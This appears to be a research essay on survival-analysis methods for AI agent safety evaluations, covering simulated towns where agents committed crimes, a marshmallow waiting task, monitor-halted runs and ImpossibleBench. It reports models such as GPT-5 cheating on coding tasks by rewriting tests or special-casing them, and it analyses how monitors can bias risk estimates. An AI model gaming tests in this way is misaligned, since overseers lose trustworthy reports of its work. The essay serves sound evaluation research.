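| Horizon | GPT-5-mini | 4 | 2.0% | 200 |
| Kade | Claude | 3 | 0.07% | 4,120 |
| Anchor | Gemini | 3 | 0.6% | 500 |
| Spark | GPT-5-mini | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Anvil | Grok | 1 | 0.2% | 500 |
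| Genome | Grok | 0 | 0% | 1,100 |
| Lovely | Claude | 0 | 0% | 4,050 |

Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 crimes, or 91%. Suppose that all 237 took place in the 11 days through April 8, that Flora and Mira then died, and that the other eight agents survived and behaved as before. The town would have averaged about 21.5 crimes a day through April 8, with the other eight agents committing about 1.9 of them. Over the remaining six days, those eight would have added about 11 crimes to the total of 237. That increase would look like a plateau on a graph scaled to fit the Gemini town's 683 crimes.

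Dividing the crime count by the number of agents still alive, the obvious correction, fails in this scenario. The rate drops ninefold, from 2.2 crimes per agent-day before the deaths to 0.24 after them, although no agent changed its behavior. The average fell because the agents most prone to crime died, an effect known as frailty.

The scenario depends on the breakdown by agent being roughly right. If other agents committed all 115 missing crimes, Flora and Mira's share would be 61%, and their deaths alone would have left the crime count still clearly rising. But Flora probably committed at least some of the missing crimes, because the table in the paper gives Flora 28 arsons, while an appendix gives 56.

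### Dating the deaths

Without the logs, the evidence on when each agent died is circumstantial. Most of it suggests the deaths were spread over the run, with Flora and Mira among the last to die.

The language-model classifier's daily flags do not go flat on April 8:

| Dates | Flags per day |
|---|---|
| March 29 – April 7 | 25 |
| April 8 | 162 |
| April 9–12 | 47 |
| April 13–14 | 1.5 |

These flags include failed attempts and mere mentions of crimes, so they could continue after successful crimes had stopped. But the classifier flagged 190 actions after April 8. It flagged only 28 for deception in the whole run, so at least 162 of the late flags concerned violence, theft or arson. It is unlikely that all of them were failed attempts or diary entries. Akkil and colleagues also report that Flora set fire to 12 buildings on Day 12, which was April 9 if March 29 was Day 1.

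What the agents wrote and built gives some idea of how many were alive. On Day 12 Lovely published a statistical analysis of the town's tool calls, with a sample of five according to Akkil and colleagues. Lovely also built a five-column monument to agents that had died. If the sample was every living agent and each column stood for one death, five agents were alive and five were dead. Kade and Lovely later wrote a letter welcoming a planned new agent, which they said would bring the population from three to four. On those assumptions, two more agents died between Day 12 and the letter.

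Those two were probably Flora and Mira. Akkil and colleagues write that Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, and Verdict, a business news site, reports that Mira also voted to remove its partner after both had committed arson. Stansberry Research's *The AI Experiment That Ended With Death* places Mira's vote near the end of the experiment and lists both agents among the dead. It also reports that three other agents ran out of energy on Day 4. Stansberry Research, an investment newsletter, wrongly attributes Grok to Tesla and misstates the number of agents per model, so its dates may also be unreliable.

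On this reconstruction, five agents produced 187 flags in the four days through April 12, or about 9 per agent-day. The three survivors then produced three flags in two days, or 0.5 per agent-day. The rate fell by about 95%, which is close to what we would expect from removing two agents responsible for 91% of the crimes.

### What restraint would look like

If the agents had become more restrained, Flora and Mira should have committed crimes less often while they were still alive. If the count stopped rising only because they died, their crime rates should have stayed steady until their deaths, and the survivors' rates should not have changed. An evaluator could check this with each agent's time of death and its daily crimes and actions.

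Flora's behavior, as Akkil and colleagues report it, fits death much better than restraint as the reason the crime count stopped rising. Flora burned three buildings on Day 4 and twelve on Day 12. Arsonists probably didn't run out of buildings to burn either, because fires lasted only four hours and the same building could burn again. By Day 10 Flora had burned Kade's home and the library twice each. Thieves could run out of victims more easily, because deaths leave fewer agents to rob. To test for that, an evaluator would have to count how often an agent stood near someone who had credits.

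Even perfect logs of the survivors' behavior would not be enough to answer the question. Kade and Lovely committed three crimes in more than 8,000 actions. At that rate they would have committed about one more in the last six days, so finding no crimes in those days would not be evidence of new restraint.

If the town voted out its two arsonists, its population did restrain crime internally, through what criminologists would call incapacitation rather than deterrence. The town's government deserves credit for that, but it doesn't mean that any model became less inclined to offend. An operator who ran Gemini agents without such a vote could not rely on the crime count to stop rising.

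### Were the Grok agents restrained by their neighbors?

Akkil and colleagues also consider the tenfold drop in the Grok agents' crime rate in the mixed town consistent with suppression by the law-abiding majority. The three Grok agents there committed 10 crimes in 2,277 actions, or 0.4%, compared with 4.6% of actions in the all-Grok town.

This claim holds up better than the plateau under the same test. The rate per action already accounts for early deaths, and at the all-Grok rate the three Grok agents in the mixed town would have committed about 105 crimes. The gap remains when measured in agent-days. Even if all three had died on Day 4, their rate over 12 agent-days would have been 0.8 crimes per agent-day, compared with at least 4.6 in the Grok town. The gap also isn't explained by the three agents missing a violent early period. Through April 1, the classifier flagged 315 actions in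 the Grok town and 47 in the mixed one. Even if the three Grok agents were responsible for all 47, that would be 16 per agent, half the Grok town's 32.

So Grok agents probably misbehaved less in the mixed-model town. The size of the drop is less certain, because the breakdown by agent omits 115 crimes. In the extreme case that Grok agents committed all of them, their overall rate would be 5.5%, higher than in the Grok town. However, the early flags show that most of those crimes would then have had to come later.

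Less retaliation could explain the drop. Akkil told the magazine Shaastra that crimes provoke other crimes. If every crime in the Grok town led on average to 0.9 further crimes through retaliation, each unprovoked crime would grow into a chain of 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …, or 10 crimes in total. Among neighbors that never retaliated, the same agents' crime rate would then fall tenfold, from 4.6% to 0.46%, even if they started fights just as readily. Flora and Mira complicate this explanation because they provoked their neighbors a lot, but we don't know how often they targeted Grok agents. An evaluator with the logs could separate unprovoked crimes from retaliation and compare only the unprovoked ones.

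Roles may matter too. The Grok town's rate averages over ten roles, but Grok had only three of those roles in the mixed town. Blackbox, whose role description encouraged it to take what it could, committed nine of the ten crimes. A fair comparison would use only the agents with those three roles in the Grok town, but Akkil and colleagues do not give rates for those agents.

The evidence that Claude agents drifted toward crime is weaker. In Kade's role, a Claude agent committed no crimes in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town and three in 4,122 in the mixed one. If its true crime rate had been the same in both towns, there would still have been about a one in four chance of it committing no crimes in the all-Claude town. The three crimes also came from a single episode on Day 10, when Kade threatened Flora once and robbed it twice after the fires.

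Gemini agents had a lower crime rate per action in the mixed town than in the all-Gemini town (4.2% compared with 5.3%), but they seem to have offended about as often per day in both. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 219 crimes in at most 51 agent-days, which is at least 4.3 per agent-day and more if any of them died early. The all-Gemini town had between 4.0 and 4.6 crimes per agent-day, depending on how long it ran.

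### Two measures for repeated events that death can stop

Medical statisticians face the same problem when patients go to the hospital repeatedly and some of them die. Let D be the time at which an agent dies and N(s) the number of harmful actions it has committed by time s. For a follow-up period of length t, the **mean cumulative count** is

E[N(min(D, t))]

where E means the average over all agents that started. A dead agent keeps the count it had at death and adds nothing more. *Methods for analyzing recurrent and terminal events considering composite and competing endpoints* attributes the standard regression model for this quantity to Ghosh and Lin. If some agents are censored, the evaluator can estimate the mean cumulative count day by day:

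S(0) × m₁/r₁ + S(1) × m₂/r₂ + … + S(t − 1) × m_t/r_t

r_u is the number of agents alive and under observation at the start of day u, m_u is the number of harmful actions they commit that day, and S(u − 1) is the estimated probability of surviving through day u − 1. This resembles the Aalen–Johansen estimate, except that an agent can contribute many events.

The **while-alive rate** divides the same count by the average time alive:

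E[N(min(D, t))] / E[min(D, t)]

Schmidli and colleagues proposed the while-alive rate, the number of events divided by time alive, for drug trials. Mao (2023), in *Nonparametric inference of general while‐alive estimands for recurrent events*, extended it to a general class of measures, objecting that longer survival is penalized when events are counted cumulatively. *Restricted mean time lost for survival and competing risks data using mets* (2026) gives a worked example from a trial. Treated patients had an average of 1.9 events over three years and were alive for an average of 2.8 of those years, so their while-alive rate was about 0.68 events a year.

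The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose that models P and Q each run four agents for ten days. Two of P's agents each commit three crimes a day and die at the end of day 2. The other two live through day 10 and commit one crime each after day 2. All four of Q's agents survive and commit five crimes each.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Total crimes | 14 | 20 |
| Agent-days | 24 | 40 |
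| Mean cumulative count | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| While-alive rate per day | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Average of each agent's own rate | 1.55 | 0.50 |

Q looks worse by the mean cumulative count, while P looks worse by the while-alive rate. Someone who launches one agent, leaves it alone for ten days and worries about total damage should use the count and prefer P. Someone who replaces every agent that dies, to keep the number of running agents constant, should use the rate and prefer Q.

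P also shows that treating deaths as ordinary censoring overestimates the average number of crimes per agent. P's four agents average three crimes each in the first two days, and the two survivors average one more each after that. Because only half the agents are still alive, the later crimes add 0.5 to the average across all four, for a total of 3.5. Treating the dead as censored adds the full 1.0 and gives 4.0, as though the dead agents had kept committing crimes at the survivors' rate. *Model-Assisted Causal Inference for the Treatment Effect on Recurrent Events* (2026) warns of this overestimate.

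The last row of the table is a second version of the while-alive rate, the average of each agent's own rate, E[N(min(D, t))/min(D, t)]. *Doubly robust estimation of while-alive estimands in individually-randomized and cluster-randomized trials* (2026) calls it patient-weighted because every patient counts equally, while the pooled version gives more weight to those who live longer. Choosing between the two versions can also reverse a ranking. If P's two short-lived agents had committed four crimes each instead of six, P's pooled rate would be 0.42, below Q's, but the average of its agents' own rates would be 1.05, still twice Q's. According to *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events*, the average of individual rates reflects any association between events and deaths, which the pooled rate removes. But the average can be unstable, because an agent that commits one crime and dies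 after an hour has a rate of 24 a day. Holst and Scheike (2026), in *While Alive estimands for Recurrent Events*, suggest taking a square or cube root of the individual rates to improve the estimates in small samples.

For the mixed town as a whole, the mean cumulative count is 24 or 35 crimes per agent, depending on which total is right. The while-alive rate divides total crimes by agent-days, and it changes little with the uncertainty about the deaths. If seven agents died at the end of April 8, the town had 128 agent-days. If three died on Day 4 and four on April 12, it had 123. Either way, the rate is about 1.9 crimes per agent-day with the paper's total and 2.8 or 2.9 with the blog post's.

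A while-alive rate can still mislead if the event rate changes over time. *Model-Assisted Causal Inference for the Treatment Effect on Recurrent Events* points out that a test based on this measure is fair only when the underlying rate is constant. In its simulations, patients start with two events a year, and the rate rises by about 65% every 1.2 years. A patient who dies after 1.2 years has averaged two events a year, while one who survives all five years has averaged 5.3, even though their rates were the same for as long as both were alive. The Gemini town had this problem because its violence grew over the two weeks. An evaluator can reduce the problem by comparing models over an early period when nearly all the agents were alive.

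### When misbehavior causes the ending

Crime in a town can shorten the lives of both victims and offenders. Victims may run out of energy after a theft, and other residents may vote offenders out. A European Medicines Agency draft opinion describes counts of repeated events as a well-established measure for diseases in which deaths are very rare, but deaths were not very rare in these towns.

A simple model shows how such deaths distort a count. Suppose every agent commits λ crimes a day and suffers equally many. Each crime has probability q of killing its victim, and agents also die of other causes at a rate of δ a day. With no time limit, the expected number of crimes per agent is

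λ / (δ + qλ)

With q and δ both at 0.05, an agent that commits one crime a day will commit 10 on average before it dies. An agent ten times as violent will commit only 18 on average, because it lives in a town where everyone dies sooner. The average can never exceed 1/q, or 20, however violent the agents are. An observer who saw only the counts might describe the behavior as saturated, but the while-alive rate equals λ and shows the full tenfold difference.

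But that rate gives no weight to the deaths themselves. *While-alive regression analysis of composite survival endpoints* (2025) follows Mao in adding them to the numerator:

(expected harmful actions + w × probability of death by time t) / E[min(D, t)]

The weight w is the number of harmful actions that one death counts as. At w = 5, model P's rate rises from 0.58 to 1.0 a day because half its agents die, while Q's stays at 0.5. Any choice of w is a value judgment, and a single weight may not suit every death. If an agent starves after being robbed, its death is a further harm, but the removal of an arsonist may prevent harm.

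A vote to remove an agent doesn't prove it did anything wrong, either. In September 2026 Emergence AI released a second experiment with seven towns. 杨 reports in *AI模拟实验现失控行为* that in one scenario the agents voted to "kill" another agent after accepting false information without checking it. If the removed agent was harmless, its death reduces exposure without removing an offender, and the crime rate per survivor goes up.

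Janvin, Young and Stensrud (2023), in *We Need Subject Matter Expertise to Choose and Identify Causal Estimands*, criticized Schmidli and colleagues for giving too little guidance on choosing among these measures in light of the subject matter. For a town, that means finding out how the agents died. *Estimands and Cumulative Incidence Function Regression in Clinical Trials* recommends modeling whether non-fatal events raise the risk of the fatal one, and mentions a proposal to report the expected number of events and the survival curve together. An evaluator could use the logs to estimate how each agent's daily risk of death depended on the crimes it had recently suffered and committed. A higher risk after suffering crimes would suggest that violence was killing victims and so lowering the later crime count, while a higher risk after committing them would suggest that the town was removing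 its offenders.

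## A 20-step waiting task with runs cut off at the limit

In Emergence AI's towns, agents' deaths were hard to separate from the crimes that came before them. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung avoid this problem with a simpler experiment that gives each agent only two options and every run the same limit. They adapt the Stanford marshmallow test, in which psychologists left a child alone with a treat and promised a larger reward for waiting. At each of 20 steps, described in the prompt as minutes, the agent answers either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating earns one point and ends the run, while waiting to the end earns two points.

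An agent that claims the early reward does no harm and breaks no rule, because the prompt allows agents to eat at any time. The researchers use the claim as a stand-in for abandoning a commitment, so the results provide little evidence about how dangerous any model is. But the data have the same form as data on first harmful actions, and claiming the reward is almost the only way a run can end before the limit.

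The researchers ran the task 84,540 times with eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, all much less capable than the best models of late 2026. They varied whether agents could see their peers' choices and whether they had to question themselves before answering. They also gave agents an age (child, adult, senior or none) and a level of desire for sweets (craving, liking, neutral or none). Together, these four factors make 64 combinations for each model.

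### From claims to hazards

Bogdanov and colleagues treat an agent that never claims as right-censored at step 20. Such a run has completed the task, but the label makes no difference here because all such runs end at the same step. The Kaplan–Meier curve is therefore the share of runs still waiting after each step, and one minus that share is the cumulative incidence.

In the paper, 6.2% of agents claimed at the first step and 17.6% claimed in total. The hazard over the remaining steps therefore averaged about 0.7% per step, roughly a ninth of the first-step hazard.

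To measure how each condition affects the hazard, the researchers used discrete-time hazard regression. The data have one row for every step that an agent faced, with a 1 if it claimed at that step and a 0 if it waited. An agent that claimed at step 4 contributes three zeros and a one, and an agent that never claimed contributes only zeros. If h(t) is the hazard at step t, the probabilities of these two histories are

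claims at step 4: [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × [1 − h(3)] × h(4)

never claims: [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × … × [1 − h(20)]

Each factor is the probability of a single yes-or-no outcome, so ordinary logistic regression can estimate the hazards:

log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = α_t + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each α_t is the baseline for step t, and the x's describe the agent's model and conditions. Without the x's, the regression gives the same hazards as the Kaplan–Meier calculation. Raising e to the power of a β gives an odds ratio, the factor by which that condition multiplies the odds of claiming at a given step.

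The odds of claiming were 8.65 times as high for a child persona as for an adult one, and 5.60 times as high for a senior persona. Compulsory self-questioning slightly raised the odds (odds ratio 1.10), and hiding the peers' choices made no detectable difference (0.99). These ratios apply to each step, not to a whole run. For example, an adult persona with a constant hazard of 0.5% per step would have a 10% chance of claiming within 20 steps. Multiplying the odds by 8.65 would raise the hazard to 4.2% and the chance of claiming within 20 steps to 57%, about six times as high.

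The regression also assumes that a condition multiplies the odds equally at every step and for every model, which seems false. In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) analyzed 19,200 runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone. The odds ratio for a child persona was 66, and hiding the peers' choices lowered the odds of claiming by 22%. The pooled result of "no difference" therefore conceals a clear effect in one model. Agents that watch each other are not independent, so the researchers treated each trial of six agents as a cluster when calculating uncertainty.

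### Restricted mean survival time

Most agents never claimed, so the overall survival curve doesn't fall to one half and has no median. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, describe an alternative that always exists, the average survival time up to a chosen limit. It equals the area under the survival curve. If S(t) is the share of runs still waiting after step t and L is the limit, then

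restricted mean = S(0) + S(1) + … + S(L − 1)

The restricted mean counts a run that claims at step 4 as 4 and a run that never claims as L. In Manakina and colleagues' study, it was 15.1 steps for agents that could choose whether to question themselves and 14.5 for agents that had to. The difference of 0.6 steps is easier to picture than the corresponding odds ratio of 1.42.

### Totals that disagree

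The 14,025 claims in 84,540 runs come to 16.6%, but the paper gives 17.6%. The higher figure is probably an average over the 512 combinations of model and condition, with equal weight for each. The paper reports such averages for the share of agents that waited to the end, which was 82.72% when they could see their peers and 82.18% when they couldn't. The midpoint of 82.45% matches the paper's overall figure.

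The two calculations would differ if some combinations had more runs than others, which is probably the case. The 19,200 Gemini runs from the companion study seem to be part of the larger dataset, because both papers report 15 invalid runs and nearly the same number of Gemini claims. If so, Gemini would account for 23% of the runs, despite being only one of eight models.

The restricted mean of 16.47 steps is too low for a 20-step limit, because the 82.45% of agents that never claimed would alone contribute 0.8245 × 20 = 16.49. With the companion study's 19-step limit, they would contribute 15.67, and the agents that did claim would have to have lasted 4.6 steps on average. That conflicts with the paper's median time to claim of about 17 steps among agents that claimed. If half of them had lasted that long, their average would be at least 8.5. The 17 may instead be an average of medians that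 include agents that never claimed.

These discrepancies have little effect on the exposure-adjusted rate, which is 1.0 or 1.1 claims per 100 steps depending on which total is right. But the rate at the first step was about six times as high.

### Early and late failures

Bogdanov and colleagues group the models by how their hazards changed from step to step. GPT-4o mini's hazard was low throughout. Gemini's claims were concentrated in the first two or three steps, with more than half at the first step, according to the companion study. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small also had an early spike, but their hazards rose again over the last six steps. The paper classifies Qwen3 and DeepSeek inconsistently, placing them in different groups in different passages.

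A final claim rate does not show these patterns. Suppose that 20% of one model's agents claim at the first step and none claim later. None of a second model's agents claim before step 15, and then 5% of the original agents claim at each step from 15 to 20.

| | Early model | Late model |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed by step 5 | 20% | 0% |
| Claimed by step 20 | 20% | 30% |
| Restricted mean over 20 steps | 16.2 | 19.25 |

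The late model looks worse by its final claim rate but better by the restricted mean, which counts the time before a failure. A ten-step test would miss all of its failures. *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials* warns that a difference in restricted means can also change sign when survival curves cross. If the late model kept losing 5% of its original agents per step, its restricted mean would fall below the early model's once the limit reached 30 steps.

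The real late rises are harder to extrapolate. Agents in the waiting task are reminded how many of the 20 minutes have passed, so the rate may rise because the end is approaching rather than because the run is long.

Selection also complicates comparisons between early and late steps. Agents cited impulse or craving for 43% of claims in the first six steps and 16% in the last six, while weighing costs and benefits became the most common reason. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that the models have learned how people talk about waiting, or that the task makes such reasons natural later on. Part of the shift could also come from a change in which agents remained. Child personas mostly cited impulse, and senior personas mostly cited costs and benefits. If the child personas claimed early, later claims would contain fewer impulsive reasons even if no persona changed its reasoning.

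The paper's data on peers show such selection directly. The share of peers that an agent has seen claim can't fall during its run, but the average among agents still waiting sometimes falls. The agents that saw the most claims were more likely to claim themselves and drop out of the average.

### When a cutoff is harmless

The 20-step limit is harmless because the researchers fixed it in advance. Limits can also safely differ between runs if the evaluator sets them without looking at the agent's behavior. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, study how many responses a model can generate to a prompt before one is unsafe. They cap the number of responses for each prompt, and can base the cap on the prompt, but must fix it before sampling any responses. Giving up early on prompts that were producing harmless answers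 would invalidate their statistical guarantee.

A monitor that reacts to the agent's behavior breaks this condition, and other cutoffs can too. Test equipment may crash more often in runs that start many processes or produce very long outputs, and those runs may be more or less prone to misbehavior than others. A full context window stops wordy agents after fewer steps. In the waiting task, agents that had to question themselves would probably have reached a limit on total text before the others did, and they were also more likely to claim. A cost cap on each run has the same effect. A cap on the cost of the whole evaluation is harmless if the runs are in random order, but not if the hardest tasks come last.

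Changing the time unit can sometimes solve the problem. A limit of 100,000 tokens can stop runs at different step counts, but the cutoff is fixed if the evaluator measures exposure in tokens. A safe stop by the agent, however, is a competing event rather than censoring.

Evaluators can't verify from the run times alone that a cutoff was harmless. *Relaxing the independent censoring assumption in the Cox proportional hazards model* calls the assumption untestable and most doubtful for patients who leave before the scheduled end of a study. Patients may drop out because they are getting worse or because they have recovered, so the direction of the bias can be unclear. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* recommends checking whether any recorded variable predicts both dropping out and the event being studied.

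Even a random cutoff can distort an exposure-adjusted rate if the hazard changes over time. Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2025), in *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands*, give an example with 800 patients. In the first month 320 have the event, and in the second month 120 of the remaining 480 do, so the rate is 440/1,280 = 0.34 events per person-month. If half of the 480 leave at random after the first month, the rate becomes 380/1,040 = 0.37, because the riskier first month now makes up more of the exposure. The Kaplan–Meier estimate doesn't change, because in both cases 60% get through the first month without the event and 75% of those get through the second.

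### A monitor that makes a risky model look safe

Suppose an evaluator gives models G and H 1,000 runs each, with a limit of 20 steps. Of G's runs, 100 are risky and would have an 80% chance of a harmful action if not halted. The other 900 have a 2% chance. All of H's runs have a 5% chance. No harmful actions occur in the first five steps, after which a monitor halts 90 of G's risky runs and flags none of H's.

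| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Runs halted by the monitor | 90 | 0 |
| Runs with a harmful action | 26 | 50 |
| Share of runs that were not halted | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| Share if the monitor had not intervened | 9.8% | 5.0% |

G looks safer than H, although without the monitor it would cause harm about twice as often. The Kaplan–Meier estimate for G is also 2.9%, because the method assumes the 910 remaining runs are representative of the 90 that stopped. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* (Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues, 2017) shows the same problem in medicine. When doctors mainly treat high-risk patients, excluding everyone treated leaves a group with a lower average risk. Excluding them gives correct results only if treatment was random.

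If the company will deploy G with this monitor, the halted runs are competing events and the relevant figure is 2.6% (26 in 1,000). The 9.8% figure is relevant to someone who will run G without the monitor or wants to compare the models themselves.

### Recovering the risk of the halted runs

The simplest remedy is to compare the models at an early step that nearly all runs reached without being stopped by a monitor or a crash. This requires no assumption about what the stopped runs would have done. *Comparative effectiveness research with average hazard for censored time-to-event outcomes* advises choosing a cutoff that suits the question, ideally in advance, and making sure that enough cases are still at risk at that point. But an early comparison does not measure failures at later steps. At step 5, neither G nor H has any failures, and a model whose agents fail only after step 14 would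 have none either.

Inverse probability of censoring weighting uses the runs that continued to stand in for similar runs that stopped. Each remaining run gets a weight of one divided by its probability of remaining under observation. If π_k is the probability that the monitor halts a run at step k, given what the log shows up to then, the weight after step t is

1 / [(1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × … × (1 − π_t)]

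In the example, a risky run had a 10% chance of continuing, so each of the ten that did gets a weight of 10. The calm runs keep a weight of 1. Eight of those ten risky runs and 18 of the calm ones included a harmful action, which gives (8 × 10 + 18)/1,000 = 9.8%, the correct answer.

According to Xuan and colleagues, this method requires a log of everything that affects both the chance of being halted and the chance of misbehaving. If the evaluator didn't know which runs the monitor considered risky, all 910 would get the same weight and the estimate would still be 2.9%. The method also requires that the model used to calculate the weights be correct and that every kind of run have some chance of continuing. A monitor that halts every run above a fixed suspicion score violates this last condition. If it had halted all 100 risky runs, there would be no risky runs left to reweight. Xuan and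 colleagues simulated such a rule and found clear bias in every version of the method they tried. Pajouheshnia and colleagues also got incorrect estimates under a strict threshold.

Weighting can also be imprecise. Most of G's corrected figure depends on ten runs. The usual 95% interval for 8 out of 10 is 44% to 97%, which would put G's overall risk between about 6% and 12%, even if we knew the risk of the calm runs exactly.

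An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by letting a random share of suspicious runs continue in a sandbox, where they can't do real damage. Because the evaluator sets that share, the weights are known rather than estimated. Davidov and colleagues also know their weights, because they choose how many responses to sample for each prompt. They keep the weights small because large ones make the results less reliable.

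If none of these assumptions is credible, the evaluator can still calculate best-case and worst-case bounds. Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models*, use a result published by Peterson in 1976:

share seen to do harm by step t ≤ true risk by step t ≤ share seen to do harm or cut off by step t

G's rate would be 26/1,000 = 2.6% if none of the 90 halted runs would have done harm, and 116/1,000 = 11.6% if all of them would have. H's 5% lies between these bounds, so we can't tell from the data which model is riskier without further assumptions. More runs would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't narrow the gap between the bounds, which equals the share of runs that the monitor halts. Willems and colleagues note that the observed data alone can't give tighter bounds, and that such bounds are usually wide.

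The bounds are more useful when few runs stop early. If the monitor had halted only 20 of G's runs and the evaluator had still seen 26 harmful runs, G's worst-case rate would be 4.6%, which is still lower than H's rate.

When both models have halted runs, the evaluator should combine the best case for one with the worst case for the other. *Early analgesic response to interventional pain procedures in hospitalized patients* instead assumes the same outcome for missing patients in both groups. Survival did not differ significantly between patients who responded to treatment and those who didn't if everyone lost to follow-up had lived (P = 0.21), but it did if they had all died at last contact (P = 0.026). The conclusion therefore depends on what happened to the missing patients, but neither scenario covers the possibility that most of those lost from one group died while most of those lost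 from the other survived.

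## Impossible coding tasks with and without a way to stop

A monitor can halt a run, but an agent can also end it safely by declaring the task impossible or handing it to a human. Such a safe stop is a competing event, and *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) shows how much it can change a misbehavior rate. The benchmark's coding tasks have automatic tests that contradict the written specification. An agent can pass them only by taking a shortcut, so the pass rate is the cheating rate.

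Zhong and colleagues adapted 349 tasks from SWE-bench, in which agents fix bugs in real software projects, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. A language model altered each task's tests in two ways. The one-off version changes a single expected answer, for example from 4 to 5. The conflicting version keeps the original check and adds another that requires a different answer for the same input. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered tests that passed with the original bug fix or with no fix.

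The agents could read and edit the test files, but were told not to modify the tests and to stop if they found a flawed one. On SWE-bench they had up to 50 turns and 10 submissions, with feedback after each failed submission. The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Some agents rewrote the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected result, or redefined equality so that one value counted as equal to two different answers.

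The researchers then told agents to submit a fixed phrase requesting human intervention if they found an error in the task. The software ended the run as soon as an agent submitted the phrase. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less.

### Two explanations for the same fall

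*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) lists the option to stop among ways to reduce cheating, and the share of runs with cheating did fall. This may have happened because GPT-5 became less likely to cheat at any given step, or because it was just as likely to cheat at each step but usually stopped before it did.

Let e be the hazard of cheating, o the hazard of every other ending when agents have no way to flag a task, and g the hazard of flagging. Suppose that every run continues until something ends it, and that the ratios between the hazards stay constant during a run. The share of runs that end in cheating is then e divided by the total hazard. Without the option,

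e / (e + o) = 0.54, so o = (0.46/0.54) × e = 0.85e

If the option leaves e and o unchanged, flagging has to account for the whole fall:

e / (e + o + g) = 0.09, so o + g = (0.91/0.09) × e = 10.11e and g = 9.26e

At every step, an agent would have to be about nine times as likely to flag the task as to cheat. If nobody uses the option, the cheating hazard itself must have fallen to some new value e′:

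e′ / (e′ + o) = 0.09, so e′ = (0.09/0.91) × 0.85e = 0.084e

That is a fall of about 92%. Any mixture of the two is also possible. If the cheating hazard halved, a flagging hazard 4.2 times the old cheating hazard would produce the same 9%. The cheating hazard could even have risen by half if the flagging hazard was about 14 times the old cheating hazard.

These figures depend on how the honest runs ended. In the main experiment, the software sent failed submissions back to the agent, so most honest runs probably continued until they reached a limit. If the 50-turn limit was the only other way a run could end and the hazards were constant, either the flagging hazard would have to be about ten times the cheating hazard, or the cheating hazard would have to have fallen by 88%.

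They also depend on the runs being alike. Suppose instead that GPT-5 would eventually cheat in 54 of every 100 runs and never in the rest. With the option to flag the task, 9 of those 54 runs, or one in six, ended in cheating before the agent flagged it, so flagging would need to be only five times as likely as cheating.

Some of the tasks were also faulty. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks because their altered test files were broken (for example, they failed to compile). If no agent could pass those tasks, GPT-5's rates on the working ones were about 67% and 11%. The nine-fold ratio would become 7.5, and the 92% fall would become 94%.

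### What the logs would show

The two explanations predict very different logs. This table assumes constant hazards per turn and a limit of 50 turns:

| Per 100 runs | No option | Option, cheating hazard unchanged | Option never used, cheating hazard lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating | 54 | 9 | 9 |
| Runs flagged | – | 91 | 0 |
| Runs stopped by the limit | 46 | 0 | 91 |
| Average turns per run | 35 | 6 | 48 |
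| Cheating runs per 100 turns | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.19 |

Either the number of flags or the average run length would be enough to distinguish the two extremes. To measure a mixture, an evaluator needs to know how each run ended and at which turn. Bouke points out that the benchmark never recorded aborts as a separate outcome, so the published rates aren't enough to answer the question.

The first turn is the best place to compare cheating hazards, because every run is still going in both conditions. After that, the option changes which runs remain. Suppose half the runs have a 10% chance of cheating per turn and the other half have a 1% chance. The option makes the riskier runs flag at a rate of 30% per turn and has no other effect. At the first turn, the average cheating hazard is 5.5% with or without the option. By the sixth turn, it is 4.4% without the option and 1.7% with it, because most of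 the riskier runs with the option have ended. An evaluator who looked only at the sixth turn would conclude that the option had made agents more honest, although no run's own hazard had changed.

The first turn may still be uninformative if agents spend it reading files. An evaluator could then compare later turns within groups of similar tasks, or continue some flagged runs to see what happens.

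Agents in the runs without the option also had instructions to stop if a test was flawed, but the software did not let them stop. GPT-5 may have tried to stop in many of these runs and cheated only after the software returned its work. If so, the option would have changed how the software handled attempts to stop, but not how often GPT-5 made them. Reviewers could check this by searching the transcripts of these runs for early messages in which the agent declared the task impossible.

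Another result from the benchmark suggests that repeated feedback isn't the main cause of cheating. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate across models on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. If every submission carried the same 33% risk, ten submissions would have led to cheating in 98% of runs. Most of the agents that cheated were evidently ready to by their first submission. Agents could run the tests before submitting, so the number of submissions is a poor measure of exposure.

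### Newer models and other exits

Later models vary widely on tasks of this kind. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) ran conflicting SWE-bench tasks with a limit of 300 messages. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 29%, compared with 50% for Opus 4.1 in the original study. But Opus 4.8's rate rose to 74% when it had notes it had written while correcting tests that really were out of date. If every run without cheating continued to the message limit, the notes roughly quadrupled its cheating hazard. The notes barely affected Claude Fable 5.

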